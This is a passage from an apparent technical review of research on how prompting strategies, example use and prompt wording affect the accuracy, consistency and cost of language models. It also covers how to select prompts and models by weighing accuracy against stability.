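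Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting may raise accuracy slightly while making responses less consistent. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In a side experiment, each model wrote five chains of reasoning per question, and the most common answer was taken as final. Among the models that could handle this, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% compared with a direct answer, while the consistency of their responses fell by about 7%. Part of that fall may be run-to-run variation, because a model needs some randomness to write five different chains, whereas the direct answers came from the most probable token.

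*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tests wording rather than strategy. It gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, 100 exam questions with medical terms replaced by synonyms or sentences rearranged. The response rate fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and to 93–95% with rearranged sentences. The paper's formula counts valid responses, whether or not they are correct, although Alkaeed calls the drop a fall in accuracy. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

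### The strategy studies side by side

The table gives the range between strategies for individual models, except where it states otherwise.

| Study | Models and test | Runs | Strategies | Range in points | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godoy | 20 models, 4,515 exam questions | 1 | Zero-shot, role-playing, CoT | 0.1 to 1.6 | Option in a JSON field |
| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* | GPT-5 at three effort settings, pairs of research ideas | Not stated | Zero-shot, three examples | 0.2 to 0.7 | Choice between two ideas |
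| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 models, six benchmarks | 1 direct answer, 5 chains | Zero-shot, CoT with voting | Usually under 3 | Most probable option; majority vote for CoT |
| Han and colleagues | 10 models, 578 library changes | Not stated | "One-shot", CoT | About 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Right library among ten suggestions |
| Krazius and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, six sets of 200 questions | 1 | Zero-shot, 100 to 300 examples | 1.0 to 8.0, by dataset | Reply compared with the right label |
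| Cruz-Benito and Faro | 16 models, 350 programming tasks | 1 | Zero-shot, few-shot, CoT | At least 11.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Running the program |
| Liu and colleagues | 22 models, 612 conversations | 5 | Zero-shot, few-shot, CoT | 0.8 to 22.7 | Department compared with doctors' choice |
| Khan and colleagues | 20 models, seven benchmarks | Not stated | Zero-shot, CoT | 0.1 to 8.1 on GSM8K, 1.0 to 52.6 on OpenBookQA | First matching answer in the reply |

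Across a large group of models, accuracy ranges are smallest where replies have a fixed format and largest where a program searched free text for a letter. This fits the earlier evidence that poor answer extraction exaggerates differences. Poor extraction can't explain all of the variation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points in a test that ran its code. Even in that test, a program that fails because of one undefined variable may contain a sound solution.

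### Scores near the ceiling

A high score could make a model look stable because it leaves little room for improvement. For example, o3 answered 94.6% of the Brazilian exam questions correctly, so no prompt could have added more than 5.4 points. A bad prompt could still have lowered the score a lot, but none of Godoy's three prompts did.

The weaker models in the same study are a better test because they scored far below any ceiling. GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 60.5% and Claude 3 Opus 76.4%, yet their accuracies also varied by no more than 1.6 points. In the referral study, DeepSeek-V3 stayed near 80%, while human doctors scored 87%. GPT-5's forecasting accuracy was only 58% to 61% and hardly changed with examples, but that may reflect a floor, because guessing between two ideas would give 50%.

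High scores don't guarantee small ranges either. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 88.6% to 47.6% when Khan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, whatever the cause. Scores near the ceiling may partly explain the smallest ranges, but the small variation on the Brazilian exams is probably due more to the shared JSON format.

### Do newer or larger models vary less?

The GSM8K results partly support this. CoT changed accuracy by less than 2.2 points for 17 of the 20 models, and the three exceptions were all small. Mistral 7B gained 8.1 points, and two versions of Granite with 2 billion parameters gained 5.2 and 4.0. Small models may benefit more from written steps because they can do less arithmetic internally.

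The pattern does not hold in the referral study. Accuracy varied by 2.4 points for GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models there, and by 5.4 for Kimi-K2, which is much newer and had the highest zero-shot accuracy. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, varied by 3.3 points, and the older Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, varied by 1.0. This fits the idea that larger models vary less but contradicts the idea that newer ones do. Apollo also has 72 billion parameters, but it varied by 11.6 points, compared with 2.3 for Gemma, which has only 9 billion.

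In the quantum-programming tests, a model's best prompt beat its average over all seven prompts by a mean of 3.4 points for the proprietary models and 3.7 for the open ones, although the proprietary models were far more accurate. The gap could also differ widely between models from the same company, as with Claude Opus 4.7 (1.5 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.7 points).

Lunardi and colleagues found a clearer relationship when they reworded questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave more consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because some of the least accurate were also the most consistent. Four of them had identical scores on all six benchmarks, all close to chance, which suggests that each one always chose the same option. Size and age are therefore poor guides to how much a particular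 model will vary, and the only safe way to find out is to test it.

### Do reasoning models gain little from CoT?

In two of the studies, the accuracy of reasoning models changed little between prompt strategies, which is unsurprising because they reason anyway. On the Brazilian exams, o1 varied by 0.3 points across the three strategies and o3 by 0.1. In the referral study, going from zero-shot to CoT changed o1-mini by +0.3 points, o1 by −0.8, DeepSeek-R1 by −0.8 and GPT-5 by +1.5.

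Still, ordinary models sometimes showed equally small effects. In the referral study, DeepSeek-V3 gained 1.3 points from CoT and Qwen2.5 gained 0.8. Every model had a small range on the Brazilian exams, so those results can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

The programming studies suggest the opposite. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-Plus did best with CoT at recommending libraries. On the quantum tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.4 and 4.0 points higher with CoT than with their next-best prompts. Cruz-Benito and Faro link this to training on reasoning, but they call the connection suggestive. Their classification is also debatable. They define a reasoning-tuned model partly by whether its provider offers an explicit thinking mode, yet they treat Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the third model that did best with CoT on these tasks, as an exception, although the Gemma 4 models have such a mode.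 If the Gemma 4 models counted as reasoning-tuned, all three models that did best with CoT would be in that group, but so would Gemma 4 31B, which did better with solved examples.

Asking a reasoning model in the prompt to reason thus usually changes accuracy by only a point or two, up or down, on multiple-choice and classification tasks. On code, it may raise accuracy by several points, but that evidence comes from one run per prompt.

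### Does one example steady a model?

Zhuo, Qin and their colleagues found that including an example in the prompt made models less sensitive to the rest of the wording. None of the studies in the table repeats that test, which would require several templates with an example and several without.

Cruz-Benito and Faro report that examples stabilize performance, but they measure stability by how much pass rates vary between models. The standard deviation across models was 16 points with five examples, 17 with one and 18 with the default zero-shot prompt. It was also 16 with the minimal zero-shot prompt, which has no examples. This figure falls when a weak model catches up with the others, even if that model's own performance is no steadier.

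The repeated runs in the referral study come closer to testing how consistent a single model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95% interval was ±4.6 points around its average without examples and ±4.4 points with them. GPT-4o's interval widened slightly, from ±1.2 to ±1.4 points. Examples did not make repeated answers noticeably more consistent, and they lowered Claude's average accuracy by 6.6 points.

Examples can fix a model that has misunderstood the task. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether three open models could identify light-verb constructions, such as "take a walk", in which the noun carries most of the meaning. With zero-shot prompts, models tended to answer "no" for every phrase. Several positive and negative examples largely removed this fault, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 then got about 85% right. Llama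 3.1 8B reached only 66.7% because the examples pushed it toward answering "yes" too often. It recognized 87.8% of the real constructions but rejected only 51.0% of randomly chosen phrases.

The table shows a modest average gain in accuracy from examples, such as 1.3 points from the first example in the quantum tests. Only the earlier wording studies show a gain in stability.

### Models from late 2026

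No study appears to have compared zero-shot, few-shot and CoT prompts on the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The newest proprietary models in the table are from the May 2026 quantum-programming study.

Researchers now more often vary the reasoning effort, and the effect depends heavily on the task. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on company data, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points when the effort rose from low to medium, 5.9 more at high and another 4.0 at extra-high. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points when the effort rose above medium. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 91.0% at low effort and 93.4% at maximum.

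These results suggest that evaluators comparing prompting strategies on current models should keep the effort setting fixed and report it, because the 17-point change from that setting is larger than most of the differences between strategies in the table. The results don't show how the same models would respond to a different prompting strategy.

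## What it costs to find a good prompt and keep it working

The number of tests needed to find a good prompt grows quickly because each added choice multiplies the number of combinations to test. Most teams also have to repeat some of this work when the model or prompt changes.

### The bill for one search

Suppose a team wants to compare zero-shot, one-shot and CoT prompts on four models. It writes ten templates for each strategy, labels 200 development questions and sends every prompt five times to allow for run-to-run variation:

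> 3 strategies × 10 templates × 200 questions × 5 runs × 4 models = 120,000 calls

The table prices these calls for short questions, assuming that a million tokens cost $1 as input and $5 as output.

| Strategy | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Cost of 40,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 100 | 10 | $6 |
| One-shot | 200 | 10 | $10 |
| CoT | 110 | 300 | $64 |

The calls cost about $80 in total, and staff time costs far more. If an expert needs five minutes to label a question, 200 labels take nearly 17 hours. Writing 30 templates at 20 minutes each takes another ten hours. At $50 an hour, the labeling and writing cost about $1,300. If each prompt also included a 10,000-token medical record, the extra input would add $1,200, and the calls would cost about as much as the staff time.

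Cutting the runs from five to two would save 72,000 calls. New questions reduce the uncertainty more than repeated runs do, but each one needs a label. A team that pays little for calls but a lot for expert labels may therefore be right to keep all five runs.

### Costs that recur with every answer

After the search, the team pays for the chosen prompt every time someone uses it. At the same prices and 100,000 questions a day, the one-shot prompt costs $10 a day more than the zero-shot prompt. The CoT prompt costs $146 a day more, or about $53,000 a year. One day of CoT would cost more than all the test calls did, so the team should record the cost of each answer as well as its accuracy during the search.

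CoT also makes users wait. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. Asking reasoning models to think step by step made them take 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 seconds) but barely improved their accuracy. Other models took 35% to 600% longer (5 to 15 seconds) than when told to answer without explanation. Many of those models write out some reasoning without being asked, so adding a CoT request to an ordinary prompt may add less delay than these figures suggest. A ten-second delay matters much more in a chat product than in an overnight batch job.

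The wording of a prompt can change the length of replies too. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) put seven openings, from flattering to threatening, before 570 MMLU questions. They ran each version ten times on four models. Accuracy varied by no more than 3 points, but the opening that led to the shortest replies produced 13% to 44% fewer output tokens than the one that led to the longest, depending on the model.

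Kumar and Dobariya attribute the difference to tone, but the openings also differed in what they asked for. The rude one included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one asked for a single letter. A polite request for a short answer might save as much. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude opening used 9% fewer tokens than the neutral one but also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

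### Why the winner's score is too high

A team that tests many prompts and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how good it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the team tests them on 100 questions with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 4.33 points. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the middle:

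> expected excess = 1.54 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 6.7 points

The highest-scoring prompt will therefore score about 81.7% on average, although it is no better than the other nine. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

| Equally good prompts | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 points | 1.8 | 0.9 |
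| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Testing every prompt on the same questions reduces how much the best prompt's score overstates its true accuracy. If each pair of the ten prompts gets different marks on 15% of the 100 questions, the overstatement falls from 6.7 points to 4.2.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. On average, about a third of a prompt's lead over the group average is then real, because 2² / (2² + 2.7²) is 0.35. A prompt that scores 5 points above the average is probably less than 2 points better than average. It is still a sensible choice, but its development score is probably too high to promise to a customer.

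A held-out set removes this bias if the team tests only the winning prompt on it, because the team then isn't picking the highest of several scores. With 400 held-out questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the score is as likely to be too low as too high. This takes few extra model calls but 400 more labels. If the team tests three finalists on the held-out set and reports the best score, some of the bias returns. A prompt repaired to fit particular questions, like the one in Errica and colleagues' work, also needs testing on held-out questions.

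### How often the winner changes

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of questions affects which prompt ranks first. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU, varying the instructions, reasoning cues and output rules, and tested them on three open models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B). For each model and dataset, they drew five random sets each of 50, 100 and 200 questions and ranked the prompts on every set. The models always produced the most likely next token, so the differences between rankings came almost entirely from the questions.

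The prompt that won most often came first in one to four of the five draws, depending on the model, dataset and number of questions. Between two and five different prompts won at least once. With Mistral-7B and 200 MMLU questions, every draw had a different winner.

Larger sets made the overall ranking more stable, but the same prompt didn't always come first. Phi-3-mini's rankings on 200 GSM8K questions had an average Spearman coefficient of 0.91, yet three different prompts came first, none more than twice. Weak prompts stayed near the bottom, while the top place shifted among several good ones. A team that picks any of those good prompts loses little accuracy. The greater risk is drawing a general lesson from the top prompt, such as that a certain phrase helps, when a prompt with a different phrase would have come first on another 200 questions.

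Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest average:

> lower confidence bound = average score − z × σ / √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over R draws, and z sets the size of the penalty. They used z = 1. Suppose prompt A averages 76% over five draws with a standard deviation of 8 points, and prompt B averages 75% with a standard deviation of 2. A's bound is 76 − 3.6 = 72.4 and B's is 75 − 0.9 = 74.1, so the rule picks B.

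Du and colleagues tested the rule by choosing a prompt using four of the draws and measuring its accuracy on the fifth, repeating this until each draw had served as the test. Across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and size, the rule did better than the plain average in six, worse in four and the same in eight. The mean gain was 0.4 points, nearly all of it from Qwen2.5-7B with 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. The rule did worse than the average twice on GSM8K, by 1.4 and 2.0 points, although they describe it as consistently matching or improving on the average there.

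The rule may help little because its penalty is noisy. A standard deviation from four scores is a rough estimate, and part of it comes from draws of questions that were hard for every prompt. The standard deviation also measures how a prompt's score varies with the questions, not whether users get different answers when they reword a request. Applying the rule takes no extra work once the scores exist, but it can't replace testing on more questions.

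### Narrowing the field in stages

Many of the 120,000 calls in the example go to prompts with little chance of winning. A staged search tries every prompt on a few questions, drops the weakest and uses the remaining calls to test the others. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) uses this method to tune LLM judges that pick the better of two replies. It combines 80 prompts, seven open models, four settings for randomness and two ways of showing the replies (in one order or in both), which makes 4,480 judge configurations.

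| Round | Judge configurations | Instructions for each | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,480 | 400 | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.4 million |
| 3 | 400 | 3,548 | 1.4 million |

After each round, only the judges with the best agreement with human preferences for their cost were kept. The three rounds required about 4.7 million verdicts in total, whereas running every judge on all 3,548 instructions would have required 15.9 million.

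Salinas and colleagues put the cost of the search at about $2,000, compared with an estimated $2 million for evaluating that many judges the usual way. Staging reduced the number of verdicts by about 70%, which explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from using a cheaper test. In the usual method, each judge scores replies from many models, and the evaluator compares the resulting ranking of the models with a human ranking. Salinas and colleagues instead compared individual verdicts with existing human preferences, which separated good judges from bad ones with far fewer verdicts.

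They then checked the winners on 3,000 new instructions. Their best large judge agreed with people on 49%, compared with 33% for guessing. An established judge prompt, run on GPT-4o mini, reached 50% but cost $1.20 per thousand verdicts, compared with $0.48 for their judge.

The team in the earlier example has 120 combinations of template and model. It could test all of them once on 70 questions, then the best 40 once on all 200, and finally the best 13 five times on all 200. That takes 8,400 + 8,000 + 13,000 = 29,400 calls, about a quarter of the original number, though all 200 questions still need labels. A good prompt may score badly by chance in an early round and be dropped. On 70 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is safer to drop only the clearly weak prompts in the first round. A team that wants to compare strategies also has to keep a few templates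 for each one until the end, or it will learn only which strategy had the best early scores.

### When the model changes

The best prompt for one model may not be the best for its replacement. *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account of moving a company's search application to newer models, quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. OpenAI warns there that prompts written for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. Developers would then need to state any rules they had left the old model to infer.

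Similar models seem to share good prompts more often than different ones do. Salinas and colleagues found that prompts tended to work well either for the small judges or for the large ones. A solved example, for instance, helped large judges but confused small ones. Sadrieh found that two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. With around six templates per dataset, chance alone would produce a match at least one time in six.

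Even so, an old prompt can do well on a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a prompt that a company had tuned for Claude 3 Haiku and then tried on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual rewriting nor an automatic prompt optimizer produced a clearly better version. With the optimizer's prompts, the model made fewer errors on the company's basic test set, partly because it said "I don't know" more often, but it was less accurate on questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset.

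*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested transfer more broadly by taking prompts that an optimizer had tuned on chess puzzles for one model and giving them to others. Four models improved significantly with a prompt tuned for a different model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose from 14.49% to 17.59% with a prompt tuned for a weaker model. The benefit depended on the pair of models. The study's one-sided tests could detect only improvements, so they don't show how often a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy.

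The old prompt may still be good enough, so the cheapest first step is to test it on the new model. In the example, that takes five runs of 200 questions, or 1,000 calls, compared with 30,000 for a full search on one model. The team can also reuse its labels, which were the most expensive part. However, with 200 questions, the team can reliably detect only a large drop. If 10% of the marks change between the models, the drop must be about 6 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

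### When someone edits the prompt

Small prompt edits can break an application even when the model stays the same. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* compares prompts that state the required output format with prompts that only imply it. When the format was stated, 8 of 48 verdicts recorded a serious break in the format. When it was only implied, 34 of 48 did, and the average quality score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. A developer could cause the same kind of failure by removing a format instruction that seems redundant.

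The size of that effect is uncertain because LLM judges decided what counted as a break, and their decisions can change with the judge prompt. In the study, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved Gemini replies under three versions of that prompt. With the original version, it judged that all eight broke the format, and the average score was 0. With the next two, it judged that none did, and the averages were 8 and 10. Eight replies are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but they show that scores from different judge versions shouldn't be averaged together. The study recommends using fixed versions of the task and judge prompts and monitoring whether outputs remain valid.

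When a program parses the replies, it can also monitor the prompt without a judge by counting the replies it fails to parse after each edit. This works on unlabelled requests and costs nothing beyond the calls. It doesn't measure whether the parsed answers are right, so a change to the instructions or examples still needs a test on labelled questions.

### Combining answers from several prompts

A team can spend resources on making its results depend less on any one prompt, instead of repeatedly searching for the best one. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from changing the wording or layout of prompts, not the strategy.

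*Mind Your Format* (2024) proposed template ensembles, which put the same question through N templates, average the probabilities of each answer and pick the answer with the highest average. With five templates, this raised accuracy for all the models tested on a set of film reviews. However, an ensemble takes N times as many calls, and a small one can do worse if it includes a bad template.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 52 tasks, using prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and the numbering of options. It found the same weakness in averaging probabilities, which significantly narrowed the range for four of eight open models but lowered accuracy.

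When an ensemble averages probabilities across templates, one confidently wrong template can outweigh the others. Suppose there are two options, and two templates give the right one a probability of 0.60 while a third gives it 0.01. The average is 0.40, so the ensemble picks the wrong option, but a majority vote would pick the right one. Voting also works with services that return only text. Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, using ten of the tasks.

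| Model | Average range, single template | Average range, majority vote | Accuracy, single template | Accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points | 1.8 points | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points | 74.1% | 74.2% |

A team using five templates would therefore pay five times as much per answer to narrow the range by less than 2 points, with almost no gain in accuracy. That may be worthwhile for tasks where the range is much wider than average, such as those where it reached 8 to 10 points.

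Voting across strategies could help more, because different strategies may fail on different questions. In the earlier example of ten questions, each strategy got 70% right, but no two missed the same question, so a vote would get all ten right. Real strategies share many of their errors. If three strategies were each right 70% of the time, a vote on yes-or-no questions would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, and 70% if they always failed together. The vote also costs more than CoT alone, because it needs a CoT reply plus the replies from the other strategies.

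Classification offers a cheaper option called batch calibration. A program collects the model's probabilities for a batch of unlabelled questions and corrects each label for how strongly the model favours it overall:

> corrected score = log probability of the label for this question − its average log probability over the batch

This resembles Zhao and colleagues' "N/A" correction, but it estimates the bias from real questions. It adds almost no running cost. Seleznyov and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy for all eight open models and significantly narrowed the range for six. However, it needs access to probabilities and assumes that the labels are about equally common. When they made one label account for 90% of the questions, batch calibration deteriorated more than any other method. It would therefore be a poor choice for fraud detection, where nearly every case is innocent.

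### Searching for a prompt that flips less

A team can also search for a single prompt whose answers survive rewording, which adds nothing to the cost of each answer later. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, did this for programs that extract facts from medical records. They scored each candidate prompt by

> score = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × flip rate

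In each round of the search, a language model sees examples of wrong and unstable answers and proposes new prompts, and the program keeps the best-scoring one. To measure flips, which are answers that change when the prompt is reworded, a language model paraphrases each candidate prompt. With three paraphrases, every candidate must be run four times instead of once.

The researchers compared a prompt search that optimized only accuracy with one that gave accuracy and flips equal weight. The models had to decide whether a patient's chart supported an instruction, whether another model's response was correct, and which type of multiple sclerosis (MS) a note described. The arrows in the table run from the accuracy-only result to the joint result.

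| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart supports instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| Response is correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
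| Type of MS | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine cases, by 7.4 points on average across all nine. Accuracy fell in seven, and the average loss was 3.7 points. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the loss modest in some cases, but Llama-4 Maverick lost 8.7 points on MS and 10.6 on the first task. On the first task, a yes-or-no question, it ended up with 52.7% accuracy and almost no flips, which could happen if the prompt led it to give the same answer to nearly everything.

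If accuracy and stability have equal weight, one fewer flip makes up for one more wrong answer. A hospital would probably not accept that exchange. It could give accuracy more weight, or set a minimum accuracy and choose the most stable prompt that meets it. The second approach seems promising because Kolbeinsson and colleagues found prompts for Llama 3 70B with similar accuracy and very different flip rates.

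The figures are imprecise. Each search used only 50 examples, so one example changes a score by 2 points, and the researchers repeated each search three times. The final scores also seem to come from the same 50 examples that guided the search, which would make them too high for the reasons given above.

### Training on many phrasings

Teams that can change a model's weights can also fine-tune it on the same tasks worded in many different ways. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four open models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. The simplest approach, using several templates per dataset but only one in each training batch, helped the small models most. With its worst template, Llama3.2-1B's Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449.

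The larger models gained less. For Llama3.1-8B, several methods that used multiple templates significantly lowered the worst-template score. More elaborate methods, which penalize a model for responding differently to equivalent prompts, mostly did no better than mixing templates. They reduced these differences during training, but not on new tasks. After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score.

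Seleznyov and colleagues had even less success with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training on varied formats raised accuracy considerably, but it narrowed the range significantly for only one of eight models and widened it for another.

In a thesis on the same four models, Sadrieh looked for the reason that mixed templates help so little. During training, each template produces a gradient, a list of small proposed changes to the weights. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

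1. It discards the smallest changes that each template proposes.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes with the same sign as the total.

Suppose three templates would change one weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6. Averaging all three gives +0.07, so the weight hardly moves. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES drops the −0.6 and averages the other two, which gives +0.4.

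On the two small models, the method roughly halved how much each question's score varied across templates. Qwen3-0.6B also became more accurate, but Llama3.2-1B scored lower than with simpler mixing. The method had no such advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, so it is unclear whether model size or the type of training was responsible. The method acts on differences between questions, which account for much of the variation, and it did little to raise the worst template's overall score. It also stores a separate gradient for each template, so ten templates require ten times as much gradient memory, although this can be split across several processors.

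Putting solved examples in the prompt is an alternative to training. With four examples, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.660, compared with 0.634 after training on one template and 0.673 after the best training on several. The other three models scored lower with examples than after even single-template training. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that training is a one-time cost, whereas examples add to the cost of every call. At the prices used above, four examples of 100 tokens each would add $40 a day for 100,000 questions. Avoiding that charge would recover the cost of a $5,000 training run after 125 days, provided the team kept the same model that long.

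## Weighing accuracy against stability when choosing a model

Testing several models with several prompts produces a list of accuracies for each model. To choose a model, a team has to reduce each list to a single number or compare the lists another way. The usual methods can produce different rankings of the same two models, and each suits a different kind of use.

### Five decision rules

In the formulas below, Aₚ is a model's accuracy with prompt p, Ā is its average accuracy over all the prompts, and s is the standard deviation of those accuracies.

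The best-strategy rule compares the models' highest accuracies:

> score = highest Aₚ

Comparing models by the accuracy of their best prompt suits a team that will test several prompts, choose one and keep it, because the accuracy of the rejected prompts won't affect users. The team should still confirm the chosen prompt's score on held-out questions.

When prompts vary and every right answer is worth the same, the average is a better guide. Some kinds of prompt may be more common than others, so the general form is a weighted mean:

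> score = Σ wₚ × Aₚ

Here wₚ is the share of requests that resemble prompt p. Equal weights give Ā.

The worst-case rule compares the lowest accuracies:

> score = lowest Aₚ

Judging models by their lowest score across prompts suits a team that can't control the prompt and would be badly hurt by a period of low accuracy. Adding prompts can lower that score but never raise it, so with dozens of templates a low percentile is steadier. The 5th percentile, for example, is the accuracy that 95% of the templates exceed. Three strategies are too few for a percentile to be useful.

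A penalized mean combines accuracy and stability in one number:

> score = Ā − λ × s

The team chooses λ, the number of points of average accuracy it would give up to reduce the standard deviation by one point. If λ is 0, the score is just the average accuracy.

The last rule doesn't require an exchange rate between accuracy and stability. The team drops a model only if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The remaining models are the Pareto set. This rule is a sensible first step, but it often leaves several models to choose from.

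The penalized mean resembles the lower confidence bound that Du and colleagues used to choose prompts. That bound subtracts z × σ / √R, where R is the number of tests, so its penalty shrinks as R grows. Suppose one model averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another averages 78% with a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 1, the penalized means are 72 and 76, regardless of how many prompts the team tests. With z = 1, the lower confidence bounds are 76 and 77 after four tests, but 79.2 and 77.8 after 100. The first model has the higher bound with more than nine tests.

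The bound's penalty shrinks because more tests reduce uncertainty about the average, but the first model is as unstable after 100 tests as it was after four. A team that wants to avoid unstable models therefore needs the penalized mean or a worst-case rule. It can use the confidence bound to guard against an average that is high by chance.

### Two Gemma models under the five rules

Manik and Wang's weighted scores for the two leading Gemma models show how much the choice of rule can matter. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 0.776 with the zero-shot prompt, 0.724 with CoT and 0.699 with few-shot CoT. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.751, 0.742 and 0.758 with the same three prompts.

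| Measure | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0.776 | 0.758 | 26B-A4B |
| Mean | 0.733 | 0.750 | E4B |
| Worst strategy | 0.699 | 0.742 | E4B |
| Range | 0.077 | 0.016 | E4B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.701 | 0.744 | E4B |

The result of the Pareto rule depends on how the team measures accuracy. If the team uses mean accuracy, E4B is both more accurate and more stable, so the rule eliminates 26B-A4B. If it uses accuracy with the best strategy, each model is better on one of the two measures, so the rule keeps both.

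E4B still has the higher mean with the larger samples of questions (0.740 against 0.723). It also leads, by 0.765 to 0.752, without TruthfulQA, where the program couldn't read many of the replies. However, the significance tests compared single configurations, so they don't show whether the gap between the means could be due to chance.

The ordinary mean also weights the strategies equally, as if each were used for a third of requests. If more requests are zero-shot and the rest are split evenly between the other two strategies, the 26B-A4B model has the higher weighted mean once the zero-shot share exceeds about 61%. A product where most people type a bare question could easily exceed that share.

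The larger model's win on best strategy is uncertain too. Its lead of 1.8 points wasn't significant even before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). Manik and Wang also drew 1,000 random subsets from the larger samples, and 26B-A4B with the zero-shot prompt came first in 926 of them. But the subsets shared many questions, because each used 238 of the same 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and the same 238 MATH problems. The result therefore shows that the lead rarely depends on which of these questions the test includes, not that the model has a 93% chance of leading on new ones.

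A team might reasonably treat the best configurations as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as memory use. Few-shot CoT with E4B scored highest under memory limits of 16, 24 and 48 GB. The 26B-A4B model needed 48.07 GB, just over the largest limit.

### When sensitivity is an advantage

If two models have the same average accuracy, the more prompt-sensitive one performs badly with more prompts, but it also performs well with more. A team that can find the prompts that work well benefits from this variation.

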